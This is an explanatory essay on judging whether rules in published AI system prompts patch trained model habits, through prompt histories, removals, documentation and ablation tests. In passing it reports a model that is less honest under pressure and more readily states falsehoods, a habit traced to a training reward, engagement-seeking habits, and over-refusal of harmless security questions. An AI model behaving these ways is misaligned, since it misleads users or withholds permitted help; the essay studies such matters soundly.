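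The same prompt's definition of sensitive financial information is just as detailed. It includes a person's salary and the amount they have saved towards a goal, but not the goal itself, their rent or the name of their bank. These details might reflect cases that Claude got wrong, but a privacy team would have to draw the boundary somewhere for any model that remembered things about its users.

The details that suggest a rule is a patch describe what a model keeps producing. In *System Prompts 2025*, Branwen (2025) describes how such details got into his own system prompt. He asked Google's Gemini 3 for a very short story about an aunt who becomes Ming the Merciless. The first few versions contained lines like "The transformation was not biological; it was geological", so he banned such tics in the prompt. Hardly anybody would think to forbid that sentence pattern before seeing it.

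A vague rule is much weaker evidence of a trained quirk than a specific rule on the same subject. The Claude prompt that Breunig read in 2025 included a rule against hackneyed imagery and predictable rhymes in poetry. Claude may well have written that kind of verse, but so do most beginners, and an editor could give the same advice to anyone.

One rule can contain both kinds of detail. The copyright section forbids Claude from refusing to draw a famous character and then using "alternative" elements that still produce the same picture. In explaining the birthday banner example, Anthropic approves of an unrelated design "rather than a disguised variant". The ban on drawing the character has a legal purpose, but the part about disguises describes a way for a model to obey the ban badly. Anthropic may have added that part after Claude refused to draw Sonic in a test and then drew a blue hedgehog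 with different shoes.

### Oddness, exceptions, reasons and samples

An odd prohibition is good evidence of a patch if nobody would have thought of it in advance. The rules on goblins and asterisks both meet this condition. But what seems odd depends on what the reader knows. The Opus 4.6 prompt forbids Claude from suggesting holding ice cubes or snapping rubber bands as ways of coping with the urge to self-harm. This rule may puzzle someone who has never heard the advice, but a clinician would recognise the advice and could have written the rule without seeing Claude give it.

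A rule's narrow exceptions can suggest that it patches a trained quirk or that it has another purpose. The ban on emotes, like the goblin rule, lets users ask for what it forbids, which fits a patch. But the emoji rule makes an exception for users who ask for an emoji or whose last message contained one, which could just as easily reflect a preference for matching the user's manner. The exception for lyrics from before 1929 comes from copyright law. The "genuinely" rule has no exception, presumably because people rarely ask for the word.

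A stated reason is of limited help in identifying why a rule was added, because developers write it to guide the model, not to record the rule's origin. Anthropic banned the same three words in February without a reason and in September with one, so the presence of a reason doesn't show where the ban came from. In September, Anthropic explained what is wrong with the words but didn't mention that Claude overuses them.

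The stated reason for a rule may also leave out the main motive. *Models learn how value words are used not what they mean* argues that Claude's copyright refusals are worded as respect for creators, while the verifiable motive is the risk of lawsuits. Anthropic could care about both, but only the risk of lawsuits explains a cut-off year.

Sample exchanges reveal more about a rule's purpose when they include a mistake. Someone inventing a model answer only has to imagine good behaviour, as with the skateboarding axolotl. The Opus 4.7 prompt gives the request "Add this to my Todoist" (a to-do list app) and explains that the person wants the action done, not "a draft to copy". This suggests that Claude had been writing out the to-do item and leaving the user to add it.

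A rule can be a precaution even if it quotes the mistake it is meant to prevent. The same prompt instructs Claude to search for hidden tools before claiming "I don't have access to X". Willison infers from this passage that Claude's chat app had gained a tool search mechanism. Claude may have made the claim wrongly in tests, but the mechanism's designers could also easily have predicted that a model would deny having tools it couldn't yet see.

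### A rule that fits several explanations

The prompt that Breunig read in May 2025 included a rule that Claude must not assume it knows a person's email address when a user asks it to find that person's messages in Gmail. Colleagues sometimes share a first name, and Claude may have come across the wrong colleague's address in an earlier email or calendar search. Claude can instead search for the first name and ask the user to confirm which address is right.

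Breunig presents this rule as one of the prompt's hotfixes. It was among five lines about Google's services added without any structure, which fits a series of quick repairs. The mistake is also as specific as one in a bug report. Claude sees one Sarah's address on a calendar invitation, the user asks for messages from a different Sarah, and Claude searches for messages from the first.

The rule could equally be a precaution. Anyone who has emailed the wrong person because two contacts share a first name could predict this problem when connecting an assistant to an inbox. The harm would usually be modest because the rule covers finding messages, not sending them, but a user could still make a bad decision after reading a summary of the wrong person's emails.

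The rule could also be there to handle missing information, since training cannot teach a model that this particular user works with two Sarahs. But the rule doesn't supply their full names or addresses, and training had surely already taught Claude that people share first names. Claude may have tended to guess instead of asking, which would be a quirk.

The word "employees" is an odd choice for a chat app that people also use at home, so somebody may have written the line for a business customer or for Anthropic's own staff and later copied it into the general prompt.

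The rule seems slightly more likely to be a patch than a precaution, mainly because it mentions addresses that Claude has seen "incidentally", a detail its writer could more easily have noticed in a failed search than invented. The rule's stated reason, that colleagues can share first names, doesn't help to decide between the two, because it would apply whichever model was searching the inbox.

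## What can a rule's date, scope and removal show?

A reader with several dated copies of a company's prompts can see when the company added a rule, which models received it and when the company removed it. Anthropic publishes an archive of its chat prompts going back to July 2024, with a page for each model and several dated versions on some pages.

Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, describes turning this archive into a history in Git, the program most programmers use to record changes to files. The history has separate files for each model and model family, with fake commit dates that match the publication dates. Git can then show which words differ between any two versions and when each line last changed. In September 2026 Willison had Fable 5.1 build a better version, which runs once a day.

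Git compares versions automatically, but the reader still has to choose which ones. Anthropic first wrote Fable 5.1's passage about not becoming submissive towards abusive users for a different model, more than seven months earlier. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) has nearly the same passage, which Anthropic marks as a change made by 18 January 2026. A reader who compares Fable 5.1 only with Fable 5 would think the passage was new.

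A rewritten rule can also be mistaken for a new one. Anthropic's June prompt for Fable 5 already had a rule on illegal drugs, and Willison took the longer paragraph in the Fable 5.1 prompt for an addition.

### Which models receive a new rule

If a developer writes a rule to correct one model, we would expect it only in that model's prompt. The goblin rule fits this pattern. Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins* reports that the entries for earlier models in the same Codex file lack the rule. But GPT-5.4 also had a habit of mentioning goblins, so the rule's absence doesn't mean the older models behaved well.

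A rule that several models receive in the same words is more likely to be policy. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has versions of the prompt from 16 April, 30 October and 9 November, and only the later two contain a passage on children's medicines. Claude must ask for the child's age and weight if the user gives neither, look for the product's label, and give no dose from memory if it can't find one. Anthropic's 9 November prompt for Opus 5 has the same passage, word for word. The shared wording suggests that Anthropic decided how Claude in general should handle the subject, though both models may well get doses wrong from memory.

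A rule's absence from a prompt is evidence only if the company has had a chance to add it. Anthropic writes a new prompt for each new model and often leaves the older prompts alone for months, so almost any new rule will at first appear in only one place. Suppose 30 per cent of new rules are patches, 80 per cent of patches appear in only one model's prompt, and 60 per cent of other rules do too because nobody has updated the older prompts. A rule found in only one prompt then has a 36 per cent chance of being a patch. If the reader counts only prompts that the company has revised since the rule appeared, and the 60 per cent falls to 20, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

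Even this stricter test gives the wrong answer for the copyright rule in Fable 5.1's prompt. Anthropic published that rule on 1 September and then revised Opus 4.7's prompt twice without adding it. The refusal section of Opus 5's November prompt doesn't have it either. That pattern suggests a patch for Fable 5.1, but the rule's contents plainly come from copyright law.

One explanation is that the other models get similar instructions from a layer Anthropic doesn't publish. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes an unofficial copy of the full prompt for Fable 5, which already banned lyrics and poems and limited quotations to fewer than 15 words. If that copy is accurate, Anthropic had given the ban to a Fable model before adding it to the published core in September. The date a rule first appears in the archive is therefore the latest date it could have begun.

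A rule added just after an outside event may also be policy, but the timing is weaker evidence of that when such events are frequent, as lawsuits over lyrics were.

### The rules that Claude 4 lost

Breunig used removals as evidence when he compared the prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in June 2025. He had called several lines in the older prompt hotfixes, including the ones on counting letters and on hackneyed imagery in poems, and the new prompt had none of them. When he asked Claude how many R's are in "strawberry", it answered correctly. He concluded that Anthropic was almost certainly addressing the old faults in post-training.

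His comparison of the two prompts supports his view better than his test does. He found only a few scattered changes, so Anthropic had not shortened the whole text. The Claude 4 prompt he read was about 23,000 tokens long and included the tool instructions, so he would probably have noticed if Anthropic had moved the lines to another layer. Somebody at Anthropic seems to have singled out these lines and decided that Claude 4 could do without them.

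The test was informal, however. Breunig gives one example question and doesn't say how often he asked it. A model that still miscounted one word in five would get a single question right 80 per cent of the time. "Strawberry" was also such a famous puzzle that Claude could have learned the answer without getting better at counting. Breunig would have needed to test about 60 less familiar words and find no mistakes to be 95 per cent confident that Claude 4 miscounted fewer than one in 20.

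The only evidence that Anthropic trained Claude 4 to write fresher verse is the deletion of the line on hackneyed imagery, since Breunig doesn't report any test of the model's poetry. Anthropic might instead have found that the rule made no difference to the poems, or stopped caring. Training is a reasonable explanation for the removal of the line on counting letters, though Claude 4 could have become better at counting through general improvement, without training aimed at that fault.

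### Rules that disappear while the model stays the same

Anthropic sometimes removes a rule from the prompt of a model it has already released. The company says it doesn't change a model's weights without introducing a new model, so better training cannot explain these removals.

In November 2025, the prompt for Opus 4.5 had Claude put a blank line before every list and after every header, because the text would not display correctly otherwise. The rule was gone by 18 January. Anthropic may have changed how its apps display lists, or decided that the model added the blank lines without being told.

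Anthropic removed a much longer passage from Opus 4.7's prompt. The April version had a section on when to act and when to ask questions, which discouraged Claude from interviewing the user before making a reasonable attempt. By 30 October the section was gone, and Anthropic had also shortened many other rules. Some of the section's content remained elsewhere in the prompt. Claude must still try to address an ambiguous question before asking for clarification, and a new section requires it to look for a suitable tool before asking the user for missing information. A reader who saw only the deletion could wrongly conclude that Opus 4.7 had stopped asking too many questions.

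Developers may also change a rule when they release a new model because they want a shorter prompt. Fable 5's search instructions recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Fable 5.1's instructions recommend as many as needed and no more. Breunig suggests that Claude may have followed the old numbers too literally, or that the new model has better judgement. Either could be right, but Anthropic had also cut most of Claude Code's prompt that summer, and OpenAI likewise advises developers to write shorter prompts for its newer models. The change may therefore be weak evidence of how either Fable model searches.

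A developer can remove a factual line because a newer model's training data covers the fact. Willison notes that the line saying Donald Trump is president was gone from the prompt for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. The line was in the Opus 4.6 prompt but not in the January prompt for Opus 4.5, which has the same knowledge cutoff. Anthropic therefore didn't simply carry it over from the previous Opus prompt, which makes it somewhat more likely that testers had seen Opus 4.6 get the president wrong.

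### The tool that left the published prompt

Claude has a tool called end_conversation, which closes a chat permanently. Fable 5's published prompt said Claude could use it on abusive users after a single warning. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention the tool. A reader could easily take the omission as a change of policy or a sign that the new model had been ending too many conversations.

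Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, and the model described detailed rules for it. If a user asks to end the chat, Claude first confirms that the user understands it can't be reopened. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning, and ends the chat only if the abuse continues. Claude said these rules came from a separate block after the core prompt.

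A model can be wrong about its own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than a copy of the block would be. But the answer was specific, and it fits what we know about unpublished layers. The rule it describes also differs from the old one, since Claude now tries to redirect the user several times before giving the warning. Anthropic may have moved the rule and revised it at the same time. The block could also have existed under Fable 5, in which case Anthropic only deleted a duplicate.

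### The rules against encouraging dependence

Fable 5's prompt also had a paragraph against encouraging people to rely on Claude too much. It told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking, or repeat that it was willing to continue. Fable 5.1's prompt doesn't have this paragraph.

Breunig wanted to see the data behind this deletion. He guessed that at best the rules had made Claude end conversations too abruptly, and at worst they had reduced how much people used it. Reduced usage would be a troubling reason to drop a safety rule, but he was speculating, and no evidence for it has appeared.

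Anthropic kept part of the policy. Under both Fable prompts, when a user is ready to end the conversation, Claude should respect that and not ask them to stay. This covers the most obvious way to keep a user talking, but it doesn't cover a lonely user who has no plans to leave.

The deletion could also mean that the new model no longer needed the rules. None of the three prompts for Opus 4.7 has the paragraph, and a ban on thanking somebody merely for reaching out is the kind of rule people usually write after seeing the habit in a model's answers. Fable 5 may have had this habit and Fable 5.1 may have lost it. Or Anthropic may have moved the paragraph to another layer, as it seems to have done with the rules for ending conversations. The deletion fits both of these explanations as well as Breunig's guesses.

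### Comparing products and checking the documentation

A model's habit can appear in every product that runs the model, so a rule found in only one product may have more to do with that product than with the model. The goblin rule is an exception, because OpenAI found the habit in ChatGPT too but mentions a rule only for Codex.

Companies can make this comparison much better than outsiders can. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, compares Claude's chat app with the API used without a system prompt. The model handled harmful requests somewhat better with the safety instructions in the app's prompt, both in single requests and in longer conversations. The comparison tested these instructions together, so it doesn't show which ones made the difference.

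Documentation can also confirm that a model has the tendency a rule discourages. Anthropic's general prompting guide links to eight guides, each for one model or a pair of models, and most of these guides describe how a model differs from its predecessor. The statement that Opus 5 gives long answers is the main reason to think its brevity rule is a patch. The Opus 5 system card adds that the model's answers are longer and more detailed than is desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

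The same guide helps to explain why Anthropic removed a rule. Fable 5's prompt told Claude to write reports and explanations without bullet points unless the user asked for a list. Anthropic dropped that ban from Fable 5.1's prompt and let Claude use lists whenever they help with clarity. The guide describes Fable 5.1 as formatting less than earlier models. This is better evidence of a change in the model than Breunig had for Claude 4, because it comes from the developer. Anthropic may also have changed its mind about lists in general, since Opus 5's November prompt has the same looser wording.

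The documentation has gaps, though. Anthropic writes these guides for developers who build products, so they cover topics such as tool use and answer length and are less likely to mention an annoying word. System cards concentrate on safety and ability, and they also report tendencies that Anthropic could hardly fix in its own prompt. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to state falsehoods, but people outside Anthropic would write most of those prompts.

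### Following one rule from Opus 4.6 to 4.7

The ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" was in the prompt for Opus 4.6 but not in the one for Opus 4.7. Willison said Anthropic had removed it "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way". Prompts published since then can be used to check that guess.

| Model | Date of prompt in 2026 | Ban on the three words |
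|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 January | No |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | No |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | No |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes, with a reason |
| Opus 4.7 | 30 October and 9 November | No |
| Opus 5 | 9 November | Yes, with the same reason |

Anthropic introduced the ban in Opus 4.6's prompt, only 18 days after revising Opus 4.5's prompt without it, and added it to Sonnet 4.6's prompt soon afterwards. No law or public event explains the date. The ban could be a patch for both models, since two models from the same generation could easily share a habit. It could also be part of a new house style that Anthropic adopted in February.

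House style is a poor explanation for these changes, because Anthropic would have had to decide in February that it disliked the words, stop minding them by April and dislike them again by September. An effort to shorten the prompt doesn't explain the removal either, because Opus 4.7's April prompt gained long passages on child safety, tools and clarifying questions. Anthropic could have moved the ban to an unpublished layer, but it left similar rules about emojis and swearing in the core prompt.

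The November prompts are the most useful comparison. If Anthropic simply wanted Claude to avoid these three words, it would probably have banned them for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, since users can switch between the two mid-conversation. By 30 October, Anthropic had revised Opus 4.7's prompt, changing its rules on tone and adding the passage on children's medicines that Opus 5 also has, but it hadn't banned the words there.

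The documentation doesn't settle the question, since none of the eight guides is for Opus 4.6 or 4.7. But Opus 5's prompt has another line that bans stock phrases, including "honest caveat". Somebody at Anthropic had probably noticed that Claude could avoid the word "honestly" and still say it was being honest.

The ban is therefore probably a patch for the models that have it. The evidence supports Willison's guess about Opus 4.7 less strongly, because Anthropic may have removed the ban because it didn't work. Hillebrandt thought that Claude kept using the words despite the ban, and the reason added in September may have been meant to make it work better. If so, Opus 4.7 might use the words as often as Opus 4.6 did, and by October Anthropic may have cared little about an older model's style. Someone could check by counting the words in both models' answers.

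## How can a suspected patch be tested, and how should the clues be weighed?

A rule's wording and history can suggest that a model has a habit, but they don't show what the model does without the rule. The direct way to find out is an ablation, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as removing one component, in this case the rule, and rerunning the evaluation with everything else held fixed.

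Suppose an online bookshop's assistant has the rule "NEVER call a book unputdownable", and we suspect that the model overuses the word. To test this, we would:

1. Fix the exact version of the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt, then save one copy of the prompt with the rule and one without it. If the prompt gives a reason or an example for the rule, we remove that too, since the model could work out the rule from it.
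2. Write a set of ordinary requests, such as "What should I read on a long train journey?", and a set that directly asks for the behaviour, such as "Write a blurb that calls this thriller unputdownable."
3. Send every request to both copies, each time in a new conversation. We alternate between the copies so that any change on the model company's servers affects both.
4. Mix up the answers, hide which copy produced each one, and mark those that show the behaviour.
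5. Compare the rates, separately for each set of requests.

A short program can mark the answers when the rule concerns a word. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) compares five versions of a prompt using only simple programmed checks, such as word counts and exact matches. A person or another model has to judge vaguer faults, such as pushiness. Blind marking then matters much more, because someone who expects pushy answers will tend to find them.

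The requests also need to vary. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often tells people that correct sums are wrong. It said no all 20 times it was asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Isn't 2+5=7?" A tester who used only one of these questions would have concluded that the model always makes this mistake or that it never does. Most of the other failures in the study persisted through small changes of wording, but a tester can't know in advance whether a particular habit will.

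### Ordinary requests and direct ones

We need two sets of requests because removing different kinds of rules should have different effects.

| Kind of rule | Effect of removal on ordinary requests | Effect of removal on direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The behaviour becomes more common | Little change if the rule lets users ask for the behaviour, otherwise an increase |
| Legal, policy or misuse rule | Little or no change | The behaviour becomes more common |
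| Leftover | No change | No change |

These patterns overlap. A tone rule can look exactly like a patch, since removing either one changes ordinary answers. The bookshop may dislike a word that its assistant uses no more than a human bookseller would. *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a formulaic expression that appears with disproportionate frequency in a model's output. To show that a frequency is disproportionate, we need to compare it with the frequency in other answers, such as those from booksellers or other models. A copied rule that happens to suppress a real quirk will also look like a patch.

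When removing the rule doesn't change how often the model uses the word, the rate can still help explain why. If the word is common with and without the rule, the model has the habit and the rule doesn't work. If it is rare in both cases, the rule may be a leftover, a precaution against something too rare for the test to catch, or a duplicate of what training already does.

Another rule may have the same effect as the suspected patch. Suppose the bookshop's prompt also says "Describe books in plain, factual language." Removing either rule alone might change nothing because the other still works. We would then have to test four versions of the prompt: with both rules, with each one alone, and with neither.

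### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the assistant uses "unputdownable" in 10 per cent of ordinary answers without the rule and in 1 per cent with it. By the usual standards, we need about 100 conversations with each copy of the prompt to detect this difference. Those standards are a 5 per cent significance level, which means that a rule with no effect would give a false alarm one time in 20, and 80 per cent power, which means that we would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The calculation is

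n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.055 × 0.945) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.99))² ÷ (0.10 − 0.01)² ≈ 99

where 0.055 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

Smaller differences take far more conversations to detect. Telling 50 per cent from 10 per cent takes about 20 conversations with each copy, while telling 2 per cent from 1 per cent takes about 2,300. If the rule cuts a behaviour from one answer in 1,000 to one in 10,000, we would need nearly 11,000.

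These figures assume 100 different requests, each sent once to each copy. Sending one request 100 times would measure the rule's effect only on that request. Someone who tests 50 useless rules at the 5 per cent level should expect two or three to look useful by chance, so any promising result is worth repeating with new requests.

An outsider's test of the goblin rule went wrong in several of these ways. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* compares five GPT models with the full Codex prompt and with no system prompt, with ten runs per combination. The author asked the models to name a creature beginning with G, to choose a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", and to say what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5.5 didn't mention a goblin once. The author took this as evidence that training hadn't caused the goblin habit, but OpenAI's investigation traced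 it to a training reward.

Ten runs were too few, because if goblins had turned up in one conversation in ten, ten runs would still have contained none 35 per cent of the time. More runs of the same requests might not have helped, because OpenAI's staff had noticed goblins in metaphors, and the requests called for one-word answers, which leave no room for metaphors.

The test also removed the whole Codex prompt instead of only the goblin lines. When the author asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5's answer was "bad" in all ten runs without the prompt and "good" in all ten with it. The difference is far too big to be chance, but anything in the prompt could have caused it.

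Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, had better evidence. The same post quotes Arena as saying that it gives the models no instruction against gremlins, so "we get to see GPT-5.5 run free". Arena's users had sent all kinds of requests, and its chart of creature words confirmed the habit. These results cover only half of an ablation, the half in which the model runs without the rule. OpenAI's command for starting Codex without the goblin lines makes the full comparison possible. The command deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", so a tester should check that those lines contain no other instructions.

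### What published ablations have found

Companies run ablations on their own prompts but publish few details. Anthropic reported the 3 per cent drop that led it to withdraw Claude Code's word limits. xAI described the effects of Grok's three offending lines together, so we can't tell whether one line alone would have caused them. Cat Wu told Willison that even with Anthropic's internal tests, the Claude Code team doesn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the system prompt improves the results.

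Academic studies give more detail, and they often find that removing a rule changes very little. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), whose prompt rules were clearly not leftovers, tested whether emotional stories sway models that are supposed to decide cases by fixed rules. It compared four versions of the prompt, with and without the rules telling the models to disregard personal narratives, and with the story either in its original place or among the facts. The models mostly ignored the stories even without those rules. Across 10,473 responses from eight models, removing the rules shifted the outcome by 0.9 per cent and moving the story shifted it by 2.3 per cent.

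Groups of rules can be just as dispensable. *ODRA* (2026) tested the prompts for a system that writes practice therapy sessions by removing the general rules, the "should not" rules, the calibration rules and the examples, one group at a time. The researchers found negligible drops in how well the behaviour matched what they wanted. The groups may have overlapped, so that the remaining ones made up for whichever was missing.

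Removing text also shortens a prompt, which can itself affect the result. When Murray and colleagues repeated their search for odd behaviour with the Claude models' published system prompts in place, failures became much rarer but didn't disappear. The prompts' descriptions of good behaviour may have helped. But the researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model that wrongly denied true facts about inventions. It did this less when almost any earlier conversation came before the question, even one that showed the model denying things. They suggest that the extra text makes the prompt less like the short, bare questions on which the model learned the habit.

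A model with no system prompt can show more quirks than the same model in a product, but comparing the two doesn't tell us what any single rule does. A careful tester would compare three versions of the prompt: one with the rule, one without it, and one with an unrelated sentence of similar length in its place.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) used a control of this kind. It gave coding agents records of earlier work, some of which contained stray instructions, and tested 62 cases with four runs each. When the researchers deleted the lines that looked like instructions, the agents succeeded in 0.60 more runs per case. When they deleted the same number of other lines at random, the gain was 0.48. Most of the harm therefore came from the amount of text, but without the random deletions it would have seemed to come from the instructions.

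Prompt length alone doesn't always affect performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-4B on tasks that use tools over several turns. Writing the default prompt twice moved its score from 22.9 to 23.6, within the variation between runs, while adding two instructions raised it to 36.0. The change in length from removing one sentence of a 3,000-word prompt probably has little effect.

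The choice of measure can hide an effect or misrepresent it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reran five Claude Code agents in a virtual world for 30 hours, with a simplified system prompt and without the file that described their persona. It found no clear difference in the range of their activities. But with five agents, the test could detect only a large difference, and a list of activities wouldn't show whether the agents had become ruder.

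For rules about misuse, the direct requests should include harmless ones that resemble the harmful ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares 72 system prompts with no system prompt. The prompts did more to change how readily a model refuses than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. If we tested a malware rule only with harmful requests, a rule that made the model refuse every question about computer security would get a perfect score.

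An ablation's result also depends on the setup. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested 360 configurations for writing code and found that more specific system prompts didn't steadily improve the results. The wording of the prompt mattered significantly more for Java than for Python, so a rule could look useless in a Python test and still help a Java programmer.

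Testers can save effort by first checking whether a set of rules has any effect. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) studied coding agents' skills and chose five pairings of a skill with a project in which the skill as a whole had made a difference. The researchers then removed the "do" rules, the "don't" rules or the code examples, in 180 runs with four models. But this check would miss rules whose effects cancel each other out.

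### Rules that prompt what they forbid

Removing a rule can make the forbidden behaviour rarer. A model has to process a banned word to obey the ban, and this may make the word more likely to appear.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) built 2,500 prompts that told a model not to use a particular word. In its opening example, a model asked for the capital of France and told not to say "Paris" often says it anyway. A ban lowers the word's probability when the model obeys, but much less, or not at all, when it fails. These were hard cases because the question practically requires the forbidden word, whereas a bookseller's assistant can easily do without "unputdownable".

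Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that a forbidden idea rebounds immediately after the instruction, and more strongly when longer text on other subjects follows. Repetition helped the models suppress it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examined how easily the idea could be recovered from a model's internal state. The idea was much easier to recover after a ban than when the prompt never mentioned it, but harder than when the prompt mentioned it plainly.

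A ban is therefore most likely to backfire on a word the model would rarely have used. A ban could help much more if the model already used the word in one answer in ten.

Examples could have the same side effect. Willison wonders whether Fable 5.1 will mention axolotls slightly more often because one appears in its prompt's birthday banner example. He could test this by asking for a few hundred cartoon animals with the example in the prompt and a few hundred without it, then comparing the number of axolotls.

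### What an ablation can't settle

Outsiders can rarely remove a rule from the product itself. They can send the published prompt to the model through the API, but the product probably adds a great deal to it. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compares five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked copies for the same models. The published prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. If a hidden block repeats a rule, deleting that rule from the published text could change the model's behaviour in an outsider's test but not in the app.

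Companies also retire models. Once the model that led to a rule is no longer available, we can still show that current models don't need the rule, but we can't show that the old one did.

Even a perfect ablation shows only how the model behaves without the rule. It could confirm that our travel company's assistant adds weather forecasts when nothing forbids them, but it couldn't show why the company banned them.

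### Combining the clues

When we can't run a test, we can combine the clues using Bayes' rule. Before looking closely at a rule, we estimate the odds that it is a patch. We then multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio of each clue.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40 per cent of the rules in the bookshop's prompt are patches, so the odds that any one rule is a patch are 2 to 3. The rule against "unputdownable" names a word that the model seems to use without being asked, and rules that name such a word are 5 times as common among patches as among other rules. The rule also has a word in capitals, which is 1.2 times as common among patches.

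2/3 × 5 × 1.2 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. Nearly all of the change comes from the named word. If we ignored the capitals, the probability would still be 77 per cent.

A low ratio for capitals is plausible because emphasis is common. Patsakis and colleagues found 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as CRITICAL or NEVER in 407 prompts, or about 12 per prompt. Of these lines, 639 concerned tool use, 468 concerned formatting and style, and 56 concerned harmful content.

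The result of an ablation is another clue, usually a strong one. Suppose that removing the rule makes the behaviour more common for 90 per cent of patches that name a word, but for only 15 per cent of other rules that do. If "unputdownable" becomes more common when its rule is removed, the likelihood ratio is 90/15, or 6. The odds that the rule is a patch rise to 24 to 1, and the probability rises from 80 to 96 per cent. If nothing changes, the ratio is 10/85, and the probability falls from 80 to 32 per cent.

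### Clues that come from the same source

Multiplying the ratios works only if each one measures what a clue adds to those already counted. Suppose capitals appear in 20 per cent of patches and 10 per cent of other rules, and the same is true of repetition. Each clue alone has a ratio of 2. If the clues were independent, a rule with both would have a ratio of 4, and our 40 per cent probability would rise to 73 per cent. But if the developer repeats exactly the rules that have capitals, the second clue adds nothing, so the ratio for the pair is still 2 and the probability is 57 per cent.

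The error grows quickly with more clues. Somebody at Anthropic probably wrote down the three words in Claude's ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" together, for one reason. A reader who starts from 40 per cent and counts each word as a separate clue with a ratio of 5 would reach odds of 83 to 1, or nearly 99 per cent. Complaints from several bloggers can also be related, if the bloggers have read each other's posts.

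### Why nobody knows the share of patches

The starting probability matters as much as the clues. With the same two likelihood ratios of 5 and 1.2, a reader who starts at 10 per cent ends at 40 per cent, and one who starts at 60 per cent ends at 90 per cent.

There is no good measurement of what share of the rules in a current prompt are patches, which would be the starting point for judging a suspected one. The closest sources are Askell's account of Claude 3's short prompt and the recorded reasons for changes to four coding agents, and neither gives that share.

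The share probably also differs between layers. In the five pairs that Patsakis and colleagues compared, text about tools makes up 17 per cent of the published prompts and 57 per cent of the leaked ones, while text about safety falls from 35 to 9 per cent. These figures are rough, because the program that sorted the text was right about 73 per cent of the time in a small check. They also cover only what the text is about, so a rule counted under tools can be a patch for a model that calls them too often or an explanation of how they work.

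To measure the share of rules that are patches, a company would have to test the effect of removing each rule in a prompt and find out why someone wrote it. Only the company could find out why, and its records may not be good enough.

### Testing three real rules

To test the ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", a tester could send Fable 5.1 a few hundred ordinary requests, such as how to fix a tap or choose between two jobs. Half would use the published prompt, and half would use a copy without the ban and its stated reason. A program could count the three words and substitutes such as "frankly" and "honest caveat", since the ban may only make Claude switch to another phrase. The direct requests could ask for dialogue in which a character keeps saying "honestly".

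If the words become much more common in ordinary answers without the ban, Fable 5.1 has the habit and the ban works. If they are common with or without the ban, the habit is real but the ban is failing, as Hillebrandt suspected with earlier models. If they are rare either way, the ban is probably left over from Opus 4.6. The tester would also need some human answers for comparison, because the words are sometimes accurate, as when someone calls changing a tap washer straightforward.

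For the lyrics rule, the direct requests matter most. The tester could ask for the lyrics of well-known songs from before and after 1929 and have a program compare the answers with the originals. If the rule has an effect, removing it should make Claude recite more of the newer songs and hardly change its answers to ordinary requests. If Claude still recites the old songs and refuses the new ones without the rule, its training or a filter is probably already keeping it from reciting copyrighted lyrics. The rule would then look like a leftover, but Anthropic's lawyers could still want to keep it.

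Ordinary requests for new songs would show whether Claude also copies lyrics without being asked. If it does so once in several thousand songs, a test of 100 requests would almost certainly miss it.

The instruction "DO NOT add comments", which Anthropic found in requests to Claude Code, needs a different measure. Removing it will probably make any model write more comments, so a tester who only counted them would see the result expected of a patch even if the instruction wasn't one. Anthropic restricted comments because older models often got them wrong. Programmers who don't know which version of the prompt produced each comment should therefore check whether it is accurate and useful.

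A tester could tell a patch from a leftover by removing the instruction and running the same tasks on an older model and on Fable 5. If the older model goes back to adding wrong comments but Fable 5 adds mostly good ones, the instruction still corrects a habit in the older model and only restricts Fable 5. The tester would also have to remove similar instructions from the system prompt, the skills and the project's files, since any of them could still prevent the comments.
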